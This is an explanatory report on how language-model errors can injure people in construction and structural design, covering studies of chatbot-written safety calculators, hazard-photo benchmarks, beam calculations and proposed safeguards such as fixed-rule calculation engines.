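# Language models in construction and other safety-critical work: where their errors are most dangerous

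## How a wrong answer from a language model can injure someone

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, code or commands in response to a user's typed request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on language models. An AI agent also uses a language model to take actions, such as running a program or sending an instruction to a machine. People now use these tools for safety-critical work, where a failure can kill or injure someone. Site managers use them for safety calculations and risk assessments, engineers use them for design documents, patients and clinicians use them for medical advice, and some models direct machines.

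In safety engineering, a hazard is something that can cause harm, such as an unsupported trench, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A language model's wrong answer causes injury only when someone acts on it, for example by climbing into the trench, or when a machine carries it out directly. The answer usually raises the risk from a hazard that is already there.

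### The errors that matter

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it predicts well which words come next, then train it further on good examples and graded attempts at tasks. The finished model builds its answer piece by piece. Older engineering programs, such as a spreadsheet that calculates the load on a scaffold, give the same output for the same input and follow fixed rules that an engineer can check one at a time. A language model contains no such list of rules. Many chatbots can run a calculator or search the web, which removes some errors, but the model still selects the numbers to enter and the pages to rely on.

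Some answers contain invented facts, called hallucinations, such as a clause number that appears in no regulation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them partly to how developers grade models. Most tests reward a right answer and give nothing for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that declines. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. On its *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. That rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model got wrong or declined, not of all questions. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, which suggests that a model can get a low rate by declining often.

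A user may also leave out a detail the answer depends on, and the model may guess it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in May 2026 on five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and two generations of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). They wrote 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with the key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. When the detail was missing, the models requested it or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

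These were quiz questions, and the researchers ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages do not apply to a leading model working on a site calculation. The same behaviour also occurs in construction. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) measures how often chatbots invent missing safety values. It also measures silent failures, which are wrong results that come with no error message or other sign of a mistake.

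A model can give an outdated rule because its training text stops at some date, and a regulator can change a limit the following month. The text also mixes superseded editions of a standard with the current one, and American rules with British ones. A web search can fix this if the model runs one and finds the right edition.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of web research and customer service tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the formula measures only repeatability. Four successes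 out of five score 0.36. All 15 models had low consistency scores, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose considerably. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also changed the results for many models.

Models are more reliable on easy questions, but they still make mistakes. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's new test of how often models get easy questions right every time. For a site manager, one good answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be good. If a model is right 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it gets five attempts in a row right only 59% of the time.

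These errors would matter less if wrong answers sounded unsure, but in the test by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so the wording helps a reader spot errors, but only slightly. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by the wording alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

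Rabanser and colleagues found that when recent models, especially Claude models, are asked directly how confident they are, their answers are closer to their real success rate than those of older models. But a model can correctly report an average of 80% confidence across a hundred tasks without indicating which twenty it got wrong. On the web research tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

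### One error in four roles

How a model's error can injure someone depends on the job the model is doing. Suppose a crew has to dig a trench three metres deep to repair a pipe. The safe angle for the sides depends on the soil, since firm clay can stand more steeply than sand or previously dug ground. The supervisor asks a model for the angle but leaves out the soil type, and the model assumes firm clay. The ground is actually loose fill from an earlier repair, so sides cut at the angle for clay can collapse onto whoever is working at the bottom.

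When a language model gives information, a wrong answer can injure someone only if a person believes it. Suppose a supervisor asks a chatbot what angle to slope the sides of a trench, and the answer is too steep. A supervisor with twenty years on sites will probably look at the ground and reject the figure. One in their first month may tell the crew to dig at that angle, and the trench could collapse on a worker inside.

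**Drafting a document that people follow.** The model writes a method statement, which sets out step by step how a crew will do a job. It gives an angle for the sides of a trench, although nobody told it the soil type. The angle appears on page four, among pages of correct text, under the company's name. The crew never saw the prompt, so they cannot tell that the soil type was missing from it. They cut the sides as the document instructs, and the trench collapses and buries one of them. The firm may already have copied the same page for its next ten jobs.

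**Recommending a decision.** Each morning, an app takes the dig plan and a photograph and recommends whether the crew may enter. It carries over the assumption about clay and recommends entry. The supervisor has the final say and taps "accept", as on every previous morning. This is human review, in which a person checks the model's output before anyone acts on it, but the supervisor may have accepted the recommendation without enough checking. The tendency to accept a machine's answer this way is called automation bias, and the section on medical triage covers the experiments on it.

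When a language model controls equipment, its errors can injure someone before anyone catches them. For example, if it sends commands that make an excavator cut the sides of an excavation too steeply, a bank may give way under a worker standing at the edge before anyone has compared the cut with the soil. Even a good reviewer cannot help much at that speed. A separate controller that enforces a fixed limit on the angle could help, if an engineer has set that limit for the actual ground. Engineers grade such protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how reliable they must be.

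Rabanser and colleagues mainly distinguish tools whose output a person approves from agents whose output takes effect at once. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. The danger also depends on how many people an error can reach. A chatbot that gives a wrong angle to thousands of small builders could injure more people than one autonomous excavator inside a fenced area with working limits.

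### What makes one use more dangerous than another

Seven factors serve to compare the cases in the later sections.

| Factor | What it measures | In the trench |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the injury would be | Burial under soil can kill |
| People exposed | How many people one error can reach | One or two workers, or many crews if the firm reuses the document |
| Error rate | How often the model gives a wrong answer that matters for safety | How often the angle is too steep for the real soil |
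| Chance of noticing | How likely someone is to spot the error before acting | Good if the supervisor examines the ground, poor if the supervisor only reads the page |
| Time to intervene | The gap between the answer and the harm | Hours or days for a document, seconds for a moving machine |
| Independence of the check | Whether the checker would make the same mistake | An engineer who tests the soil is independent, while a second chatbot with the same prompt may also assume clay |
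| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the result | The crew can recut an empty trench but cannot undo a death |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because a good average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

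Assurance is the evidence and checks that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model's test score is, at best, evidence about its error rate, and it doesn't show whether a supervisor looks at the soil.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Part of the comparison fits into one multiplication:

injuries a year = uses a year × error rate × share of errors not caught × chance of injury once someone acts on the error

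Each share applies only to the cases left from the previous step. Suppose crews use a model for 100,000 trench calculations a year and 2% of the answers are dangerously wrong. If reviewers miss 10% of those 2,000 errors, and 1% of the 200 missed errors lead to an injury, there are two injuries a year. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Case | Error rate | Share not caught | Chance of injury | Injuries a year |
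|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| Better model | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Better check | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Better model and better check | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Much better model, but reviewers relax | 0.5% | 40% | 1% | 2 |
| No check at all | 2% | 100% | 1% | 20 |

Halving either the model's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers miss halves the injuries. In the row with relaxed reviewers, the model errs a quarter as often as at the start, but the reviewers miss four times as large a share of its errors, so the gain disappears. This could happen even if the reviewers aren't lazy, since the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to see. Injuries also return to two a year if the improvement leads twice as many crews to use the model.

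The formula counts all injuries equally, whatever their severity, and counts at most one injured person per error. It also gives an average, which may not show how errors cluster. The 200 uncaught errors at the starting point might be 200 separate mistakes, or one mistake in a template that 200 sites share. In the second case, one correction would fix all of them, but a week of heavy rain before that correction might collapse several trenches.

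The result also doesn't show how many injuries the model adds, because people doing the same calculation by hand make mistakes too. If they got it dangerously wrong 3% of the time, under the same review, three people a year would be hurt and the model would be an improvement.

### How dangerous the work already is

Once someone acts on an error, the chance of injury depends heavily on the workplace. Official death figures show roughly where the hazards are. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counted 126 workers killed in the year to March 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 5,070 deaths in its *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The table adds the British construction rate from Clark's *Construction deaths halve in two years* and the American sector figures that the trade publication Construction Dive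 took from the BLS census. A dash means these sources give no matching figure.

| Sector | British deaths, 2025/26 | British rate per 100,000 workers | US deaths, 2024 | US rate per 100,000 full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 126 | 0.37 | 5,070 | 3.3 |
| Construction | 25 | 1.23 | 1,034 | 9.2 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing (US figure includes hunting) | 22 | 8.09 | 475 | 20.9 |
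| Waste and recycling | – | 5.47 | – | – |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas extraction | – | – | 92 | 13.8 |
| Transport and warehousing | – | – | 865 | 12.2 |

Construction has the most deaths of any main British sector, but farm workers face a much higher individual risk. Falls are the leading cause of construction deaths in both Britain and the United States. They caused 12 of the 25 British deaths and 389 of the American ones, though the US figure includes slips and trips. Trench collapses are part of a smaller American category, collapse and engulfment, which accounted for 80 deaths across all industries.

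The two countries' rates are not comparable because the British count leaves out road accidents and deaths in air and sea travel, while transport incidents make up 38.2% of the American total. The American total also includes homicides, suicides and drug overdoses at work. Both counts exclude most deaths from disease. In Britain, past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes an estimated 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The British figures are provisional, and HSE has raised the previous year's total from 124 to 128.

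In the British report, self-employed people make up about 15% of the workforce and around a third of the deaths. HSE attributes this partly to the industries they work in, but their death rate is also generally higher than that of employees in the same industry. A roofer working alone who asks a chatbot how to secure a ladder probably has no safety manager who would notice an error in the answer.

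These figures measure the existing danger in each kind of work. They don't show whether AI has caused any harm. British construction deaths fell from 51 to 35 to 25 over three years, and nothing in the data connects the decline to software. Swings that large would also hide a handful of deaths from AI errors. HSE's report sorts deaths by industry, kind of accident, age and employment status, among other things, but not by the source of the advice a worker followed. If someone fell from a roof because a chatbot's work plan left out the guard rails, the death would be recorded as a fall from a height.

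## Safety calculators written by chatbots for building sites

Accident records don't show whether a worker followed a chatbot's advice, so the evidence on construction comes mainly from tests of the models. S M Jamil Uddin, a construction researcher at Colorado State University, ran one of the most direct of these tests for the paper *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*. In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language, a language model writes it, and the person uses it without reading the code. A foreman with no training in programming can get a scaffold calculator this way and keep it on a phone, so an error in its formula would affect every job where it is used.

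### How the test worked

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, generated 150 requests for safety tools, on topics such as scaffolds, trenches, falls, cranes and ladders. It wrote 50 each in the voice of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. The safety manager's requests use technical terms and cite clauses from the construction rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The foreman's requests are hurried and informal, such as one for "a quick app" to check whether a 15-foot trench needs a shield. The construction worker's requests omit, by design, numbers that the calculation needs.

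Uddin sent each request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as examples of the models behind the free chatbots that site staff would probably use. This produced 450 Python programs. Every request came with the same instructions to write a program that runs without human input and to fill in realistic test values for anything missing.

Each program then ran for up to five seconds in a sandbox, an isolated space on a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program contained invented site values and whether its logic matched OSHA's rules.

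Of the 450 programs, 85.3% ran and 66 crashed. Of the 384 that ran, 174 applied the safety rules wrongly, a silent failure rate of 45.3% (95% confidence interval: 40.3% to 50.4%).

| Model | Crashed | Ran with wrong logic | Ran with correct logic | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48 | 36 | 66 | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 80 | 62 | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 58 | 82 | 41.4% |
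| All | 66 | 174 | 210 | 45.3% |

On a building site, a crash is safer than a silent failure because the program gives no answer for anyone to act on. GPT-4o mini crashed least often and had the most silent failures. Uddin attributes Haiku's lower rate of silent failures largely to its many crashes. But that rate excludes crashed programs, so crashes would lower it only if the programs that crashed were more likely than the others to contain wrong logic.

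Only 16% of the programs contained code to handle errors such as bad input, and 31.6% gave no clear verdict. For example, some printed a maximum load but not whether the planned load exceeded it.

The grader found invented site values in 64.7% of the programs for the safety manager, 82.0% for the foreman and 87.3% for the worker. The difference between the foreman and the worker could be due to chance. Invented values were about 1.3 times as common in the foreman's programs as in the safety manager's. The paper describes the foreman's requests as about 2.5 times more likely to produce them, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the percentages.

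### The scaffold plank and the trench

The foreman asked in one request for a phone tool to work out whether some scaffold planks would break with two men on them. The request didn't give the men's weights or the planks' strength. The program assumed that each man weighed 180 pounds and that the planks could hold 500 pounds. Two men would weigh 360 pounds, which is less than 500, so the program reported that the planks were safe.

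OSHA requires a scaffold to support its own weight plus at least four times its intended load. Even without counting their own weight, the planks must hold 4 × 360 = 1,440 pounds, nearly three times the program's figure. Planks that hold 500 pounds may carry an intended load of only 500 ÷ 4 = 125 pounds, which is less than the weight of one of the men.

The program guesses the weights and strength, and it omits a factor of four. The foreman could correct the guesses by entering the real numbers, but without the factor of four the program would still approve weak planks.

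In the trench example, the safety manager cited the exact clause, 1926.652(a)(1), in the initial request. The clause requires a protective system, such as a shield or sloped sides, in every trench except those entirely in stable rock and those less than 5 feet deep where a competent person finds no sign of a possible cave-in. OSHA sorts other ground into types A, B and C, from firmest to weakest, but the 5-foot limit is the same for all three.

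The program nevertheless contained a different depth limit for each soil type, and for Type B it required protection only in trenches deeper than 10 feet. Its test trench was exactly 10 feet deep, so it reported that the trench needed no protective system. It would give the same result for any Type B trench between 5 and 10 feet deep. A more precise request would probably not have helped, because the request already named the right clause.

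In a third example, the program gave the right verdict by accident. A worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. OSHA requires a guardrail to withstand 890 newtons (200 pounds) at the top edge, but the program never checked the rail against this requirement. It compared an invented rail strength of 500 newtons with the full weight of an invented worker, 686.7 newtons, and reported that the rail was too weak. It would have approved the same rail for a worker of less than about 51 kilograms.

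Uddin counts this program as a silent failure because its logic is wrong. The 45.3% figure is therefore the share of programs with faulty logic among those that ran. The share that judged a dangerous situation safe must be lower, but the paper doesn't give it.

### Which results hold up

The figures for invented values are the weakest. Uddin told the models to fill in missing values because a program that stopped to ask a question could not run in the sandbox. The grader then counted those values as invented. Uddin acknowledges that the percentages don't measure how often a model would invent data without being told to.

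All three voices came with the same instruction, so that instruction can't explain the differences between them. But the worker's requests deliberately left out numbers, so the differences may only mean that a model fills in more when a request gives fewer numbers. The 16% for error handling may also reflect the test's design, because the instructions banned programs that wait for typed input, which left little bad input to guard against.

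These instructions don't excuse the wrong formulas, since they didn't tell any model to drop the factor of four or add a 10-foot limit. The main doubt about the 45.3% is the grading, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did without the text of OSHA's rules. Two software developers also graded a random sample of 90 programs, and the three graders agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But neither developer was a safety specialist, so all three graders could have made the same mistake about a rule.

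Uddin, an authorised OSHA trainer, checked the three examples above against the regulations, so they are more certain than the overall rate. But even if half of the 174 silent failures were grading mistakes, and no wrong program was graded as correct, 23% of the programs that ran would still be wrong.

The three models are also small, fast ones from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. Each of the three had one attempt at each request. No real foreman took part, and one might have noticed a strange result and asked again.

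The study is good evidence that these models often wrote calculators that ran smoothly but had wrong safety logic. It doesn't measure the error rate for a leading 2026 model or for the requests that people on sites actually make. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes as basic as leaving out the factor of four, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published retest on 2026 models. A retest could use the same 150 requests without the instruction to fill in values, and safety inspectors could check a sample of the grades.

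There is also little similar research to compare it with. Chaudhary and Uddin (2026), in *Large Language Model Integration in Construction Safety*, reviewed 60 journal papers from 2020 to 2025. They sorted the papers into four uses (analysing accident reports, answering safety questions, recognising hazards and checking compliance with regulations), none of which is writing safety calculators.

### Safety exams and site photographs

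Models have done better on safety exams. *Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (2024) tested two OpenAI models on 385 questions from three exams of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals, a US certification body. GPT-4o answered 84.6% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 73.8%, both above the board's benchmark. Different ways of writing the prompt changed accuracy by up to 7.9% for GPT-4o and 13.5% for GPT-3.5, and none worked best throughout. GPT-4o may have done better partly because it is larger than GPT-4o mini, the model in Uddin's test. Exam questions also usually contain the facts needed to answer them, unlike the foreman's scaffold request.

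A site manager can also upload a photograph and ask a model how dangerous the scene is. *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) tested the May 2024 release of GPT-4o on 102 photographs, half from Google and half from building sites in Sicily. Four experts, each with 30 years' experience, rated the danger on a four-level scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into numbers. GPT-4o gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1. The researchers treated any score of 0.4 or more as a hazard that needed action.

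GPT-4o's score fell below that threshold on 30.4% of the photographs that the experts considered hazardous. The model may have detected some of these hazards, such as a missing guardrail, and rated them less serious than the experts did, but someone who relied on the score would still have taken no action.

An earlier comparison, *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025), also ranked GPT-4o first. It scored models on how closely their wording matched a reference description, so it doesn't show how many hazards they missed.

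*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several newer ones. It used over 3,000 photographs chosen from more than 100,000 inspection records, which were collected at more than 50 construction sites between July and November 2025. The models answered 2,200 multiple-choice questions about the main hazard in a photograph and wrote 1,114 descriptions of hazards. The table gives results for five of the models.

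| Model | Named the main hazard correctly | Judged correctly whether there was a hazard | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.7% | 72.6% | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 55.8% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3% | 79.9% | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3% | 64.4% | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 66.5% | 48.8 |

The overall score also includes the quality of the descriptions and a measure that gives rare hazards the same weight as common ones. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The newer models clearly beat GPT-4o at naming the hazard, but the best of them still got 44% of those questions wrong.

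These scores are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary site photographs. The researchers favoured photographs for which a small model's output was uncertain, and the wrong options were hazards that people often confuse with the right one. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. When the researchers rechecked 60 hard questions that Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong, they kept the original answer for 78.3% of them. The test is based on Chinese regulations and does not include the leading models of late 2026.

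The models also made different kinds of errors. Kimi-K2.5 failed badly on 27.3% of the descriptions. In about half of those failures it described a plausible hazard that didn't match the experts' answer, and in 30.9% of them it raised a false alarm about a safe scene. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, failed badly on 44.4% of the descriptions, mostly because it reported no hazard where there was one. Missed hazards are the more direct danger, but a supervisor who gets many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

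Both photograph tests measured models working alone. A model may be more useful when it adds to a person's own inspection, though that benefit depends on the person continuing to look for hazards. La Fata and colleagues cite an experiment in which civil engineering students who used ChatGPT 3.5 identified about 40% more hazards in construction designs than those who did not.

### AI tools that employers have not approved

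No one knows how many homemade safety calculators are in use on building sites. Surveys show that construction staff often use AI tools without their employer's approval, a practice known as shadow AI. In 2026 the law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 US construction executives and managers. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that every company was using, piloting or exploring AI, but only 47% had a written policy on it. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *建筑业AI普及背后 92%高管忧影子AI数据泄露* (2026), reports from the same survey that staff at 62% of the companies had uploaded sensitive information to unapproved tools. Only 2% of companies had found no unapproved use.

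Thibault (2026) reports in *Contractors worry about 'shadow AI' use by employees* that executives worry mainly about losing confidential data such as bids and schedules. The survey doesn't measure how often staff use chatbots for safety calculations. But a company that can't control what its staff upload would probably also fail to notice a scaffold calculator on a foreman's phone.

Other surveys support this. Baker Donelson's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Construction* cites an MIT survey, not specific to construction, in which only 40% of companies had official subscriptions to language models, while more than 90% of workers regularly used personal AI tools for work. Loria's *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, construction lagged behind other industries on policies for human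 oversight of AI.

AI use is growing in Britain too. In a survey covering January to June 2026, 57% of construction businesses were using AI more than they had a year earlier and 22% did not use it at all, according to Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026).

Uddin warns that someone may copy a wrong number from a phone into a permit, a written hazard analysis or a safety briefing. A homemade tool usually has no expert sign-off and no record of changes, but the employer still has the legal duty of care.

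### A calculation engine with fixed rules

Uddin's proposed remedy is to let the language model handle the conversation and leave the calculation to deterministic software, meaning a conventional program with fixed rules. The design works as follows:

1. The user describes the job in ordinary words. The language model extracts the values and selects one of the calculations already in the engine. If a required value is missing, the model flags it and does not supply one.
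2. The engine calculates only when it has every required input. Experts have already put OSHA's formulas and limits into it and checked them, and the model cannot change them.
3. A validation layer checks that the inputs are complete and plausible, and checks the result against the legal limits.
4. If a check fails, the process stops and the user learns which value is missing or invalid.
5. If all the checks succeed, the tool displays SAFE or UNSAFE, with the relevant clause and the inputs it used.

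From the foreman's scaffold request, the model would extract the number of workers, two, and flag the missing weights and plank strength. If the foreman then enters 180 pounds for each man and 500 pounds for the plank strength, the engine multiplies the men's combined weight, 360 pounds, by four, compares the resulting 1,440 pounds with 500 and displays UNSAFE.

Uddin did not build or test this design and presents its benefits as aims. A test could send the same 150 requests through a working version and compare the error rates.

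Some errors could still get through. The model might read the length of a trench as its depth, and if the number is plausible, the engine will accept it. A foreman who doesn't know the strength of a plank may guess, just as the chatbot did. Displaying the inputs beside the verdict could help the user spot a misread number, but it helps less with a guess. An expert's mistake in a formula would also affect every site that uses the engine.

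An ordinary form with a required field for each value could do much of the same job without a language model. The model's advantage is that a foreman can describe the problem in a hurry and still be asked the right questions. If the approved tool is slower than a free chatbot, some people will keep using the chatbot.

### What machine-checked proofs could add

This design depends on the engine being correct, and recent work on software proofs could help ensure that. Programmers usually test software by running it on sample inputs. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and a separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Experts used to need years to write such proofs.

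Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use) in a project with the firm Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

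According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that the programs finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of computer.

A proof of this kind would not have caught the error in the scaffold program. That program ran without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes could be valid even though the planks were too weak.

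A safety engine needs a proof that the program matches a written specification. Claude produced one of these as well, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It proved that the code for the zlib data compression format in the Linux operating system matches the format's published standard. For scaffold planks, again leaving out their own weight, the specification could be one line:

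for every intended load *L* and plank strength *S*, display SAFE only if *S* ≥ 4*L*

The foreman's program fails this at *L* = 360 and *S* = 500. The rule is much simpler than a compression format, so proving that an engine follows it is probably feasible now. Other OSHA rules would be harder to write this way. The trench clause, for example, depends on whether a competent person finds signs of a possible cave-in.

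The proof shows only that the program matches the specification. If an expert writes 3*L* in the specification by mistake, an engine that approves weak planks can still have a valid proof. Someone also has to find out how much the planks on the site can hold, and a proof about software cannot check that number.

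## Language models in structural and building design

A mistake in a building's structure can remain for as long as people use the building, whereas a scaffold comes down after a few weeks. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from a professional body based in London, lists the parts of design where engineers may use AI. These include finding the right codes and standards, setting up computer models of a structure, designing its parts and writing reports.

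To design a floor beam, an engineer looks up the load that the code requires for that kind of room and describes the structure to an analysis program, which calculates the forces. The engineer then chooses a beam strong enough to resist those forces, checks it against the code's limits, such as how far it may sag, and writes a report. A language model can help with every step, but an early error carries through to all the later ones. If the model picks the floor load for an office when the room will hold an archive, the beam will be too weak even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

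### One beam and two formulas

Suppose a steel beam 6 metres long carries 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), roughly the weight of one tonne on each metre. It is simply supported, which means that the supports hold up its ends but let them turn. The engineer needs the peak bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. For load *w* and length *L*, the formula is *wL*²/8:

10 × 6² ÷ 8 = 45 kNm

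If the supports gripped the ends so firmly that they couldn't turn, the peak moment would be *wL*²/12:

10 × 6² ÷ 12 = 30 kNm

Each formula is correct for its own kind of beam. If a chatbot uses the fixed-end formula here, the engineer will choose a beam with only two-thirds of the strength it needs. In a common grade of steel that yields at 275 N/mm², the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of the cross-section's bending strength) of about 164 cm³, but the fixed-end formula gives 109 cm³. Assuming fixed ends would also make the predicted sag a fifth of the correct value.

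A reviewer who repeats the calculation will get 30 again and approve it. Adding up the loads won't reveal the error either, because the beam carries 60 kN in total and each support takes 30 kN however the ends are connected.

The check that works is to imagine the beam cut at the middle and balance one half. The support pushes up with 30 kN at a distance of 3 metres from the cut. The load on that half is also 30 kN, and it pushes down at an average distance of 1.5 metres:

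30 × 3 − 30 × 1.5 = 45 kNm

Ends that are free to turn can't resist any of this moment, so the middle of the beam has to resist all 45 kNm. Fixed ends would resist 30 kNm and leave 15 kNm for the middle, which also adds up to 45. The check takes about a minute and doesn't require remembering a formula. But the reviewer has to look at the connection drawing to see how the ends are actually attached, because the calculation doesn't show this.

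### Why the beam may stand for years

An undersized beam may stay up after the builders remove the props. Suppose the 10 kN/m includes a safety factor of 1.4. The heaviest load the designer expects is then 7.1 kN/m, which produces a moment of 32 kNm, just above the 30 kNm the beam can take. On an ordinary day the floor might carry half that load. The mistake has used up the safety margin, but nobody finds out until the room is unusually full or someone moves heavy filing cabinets into it.

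Roozbahani, who teaches machine learning at Georgia Tech, argued in an opinion article for Construction Dive that AI errors are most dangerous in work that later construction covers. This includes foundations, the steel bars inside concrete, and beams that a ceiling and fireproofing will probably hide. In Roozbahani's example, a ground report recommends a certain number of piles under a building in an earthquake zone. Later boreholes show that the building needs more, and the designers revise the plan. Someone then asks an AI assistant whether the foundation plan complies, and the assistant finds the older version and answers "Yes". The piles may not be properly tested until an earthquake happens.

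There is therefore far more time to intervene in design than in a trench, but much of that time is useless once the work is covered up. A correction may take an hour and a new drawing before the concrete is poured, but afterwards no one has a reason to break open a floor unless they suspect an error.

### Tests against hand calculations

Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan, engineers at San Diego State University, compared ChatGPT with hand calculations in an article for Structure magazine. They used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, including its Thinking and Pro versions. The five problems involved statically indeterminate structures, which have more supports or rigid joints than they need to stand up. Balancing the forces, as in the beam check above, isn't enough to solve such a structure, because the answer also depends on how stiff each part is.

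ChatGPT attempted each problem three separate times, with a picture of the structure and an instruction to think thoroughly. It read the lengths, loads and supports correctly, even from simple sketches, then wrote and ran its own program. But its answers were often wrong, some of them far from the hand-calculated result. On some problems it was right in one attempt and wrong in another. For one structure it used a different method in each attempt.

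Fifteen attempts are too few for a reliable error rate. Dowell and Shajihan also think that an engineer guiding the model would have got better answers. But since a computer did the arithmetic, the mistakes probably came from how the program described the structure or applied the method.

Such mistakes are less likely with simpler structures. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on eight single-beam problems. The model seemed to understand the mechanics but got the numbers wrong too often for engineering use. When the researchers had it write code for the analysis instead, accuracy rose above 99%.

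Results are better on written engineering questions. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5, performed close to expert level across nine engineering fields, while much smaller models failed far more often. This is consistent with the San Diego result, because a written answer can be good overall despite one weak sentence, whereas one wrong support in a structural model can change the forces throughout.

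### Connecting a chatbot to analysis software

Dowell and Shajihan recommend using AI to prepare the input for established analysis programs, with an engineer checking it. These programs divide a structure into elements joined at points called nodes. The user has to enter the position of every node, the size of each member and the nodes it connects, the supports and the loads. A language model can write all of this as a script, a text file that the program reads.

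Geng, Liu and colleagues tested language models on 20 flat frames of beams and columns in April 2026 (*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*). The frames come from *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025). Each model had ten attempts per frame in each of three programs, the free OpenSees and the commercial SAP2000 and ETABS. A script counted as correct only if its diagrams of internal forces matched the reference solution. The researchers also built a multi-agent system, in which copies of smaller open-weight models each do one part of the job.

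| System | OpenSees scripts that ran | Correct in OpenSees | Correct in SAP2000 | Correct in ETABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-agent system | – | 98% | 100% | 99% |

Like the site calculators' crashes, the zeros are the least dangerous results, even though they look the worst. SAP2000 and ETABS generally rejected the files, sometimes over a single heading, such as "LOAD PATTERNS" where SAP2000 requires "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS".

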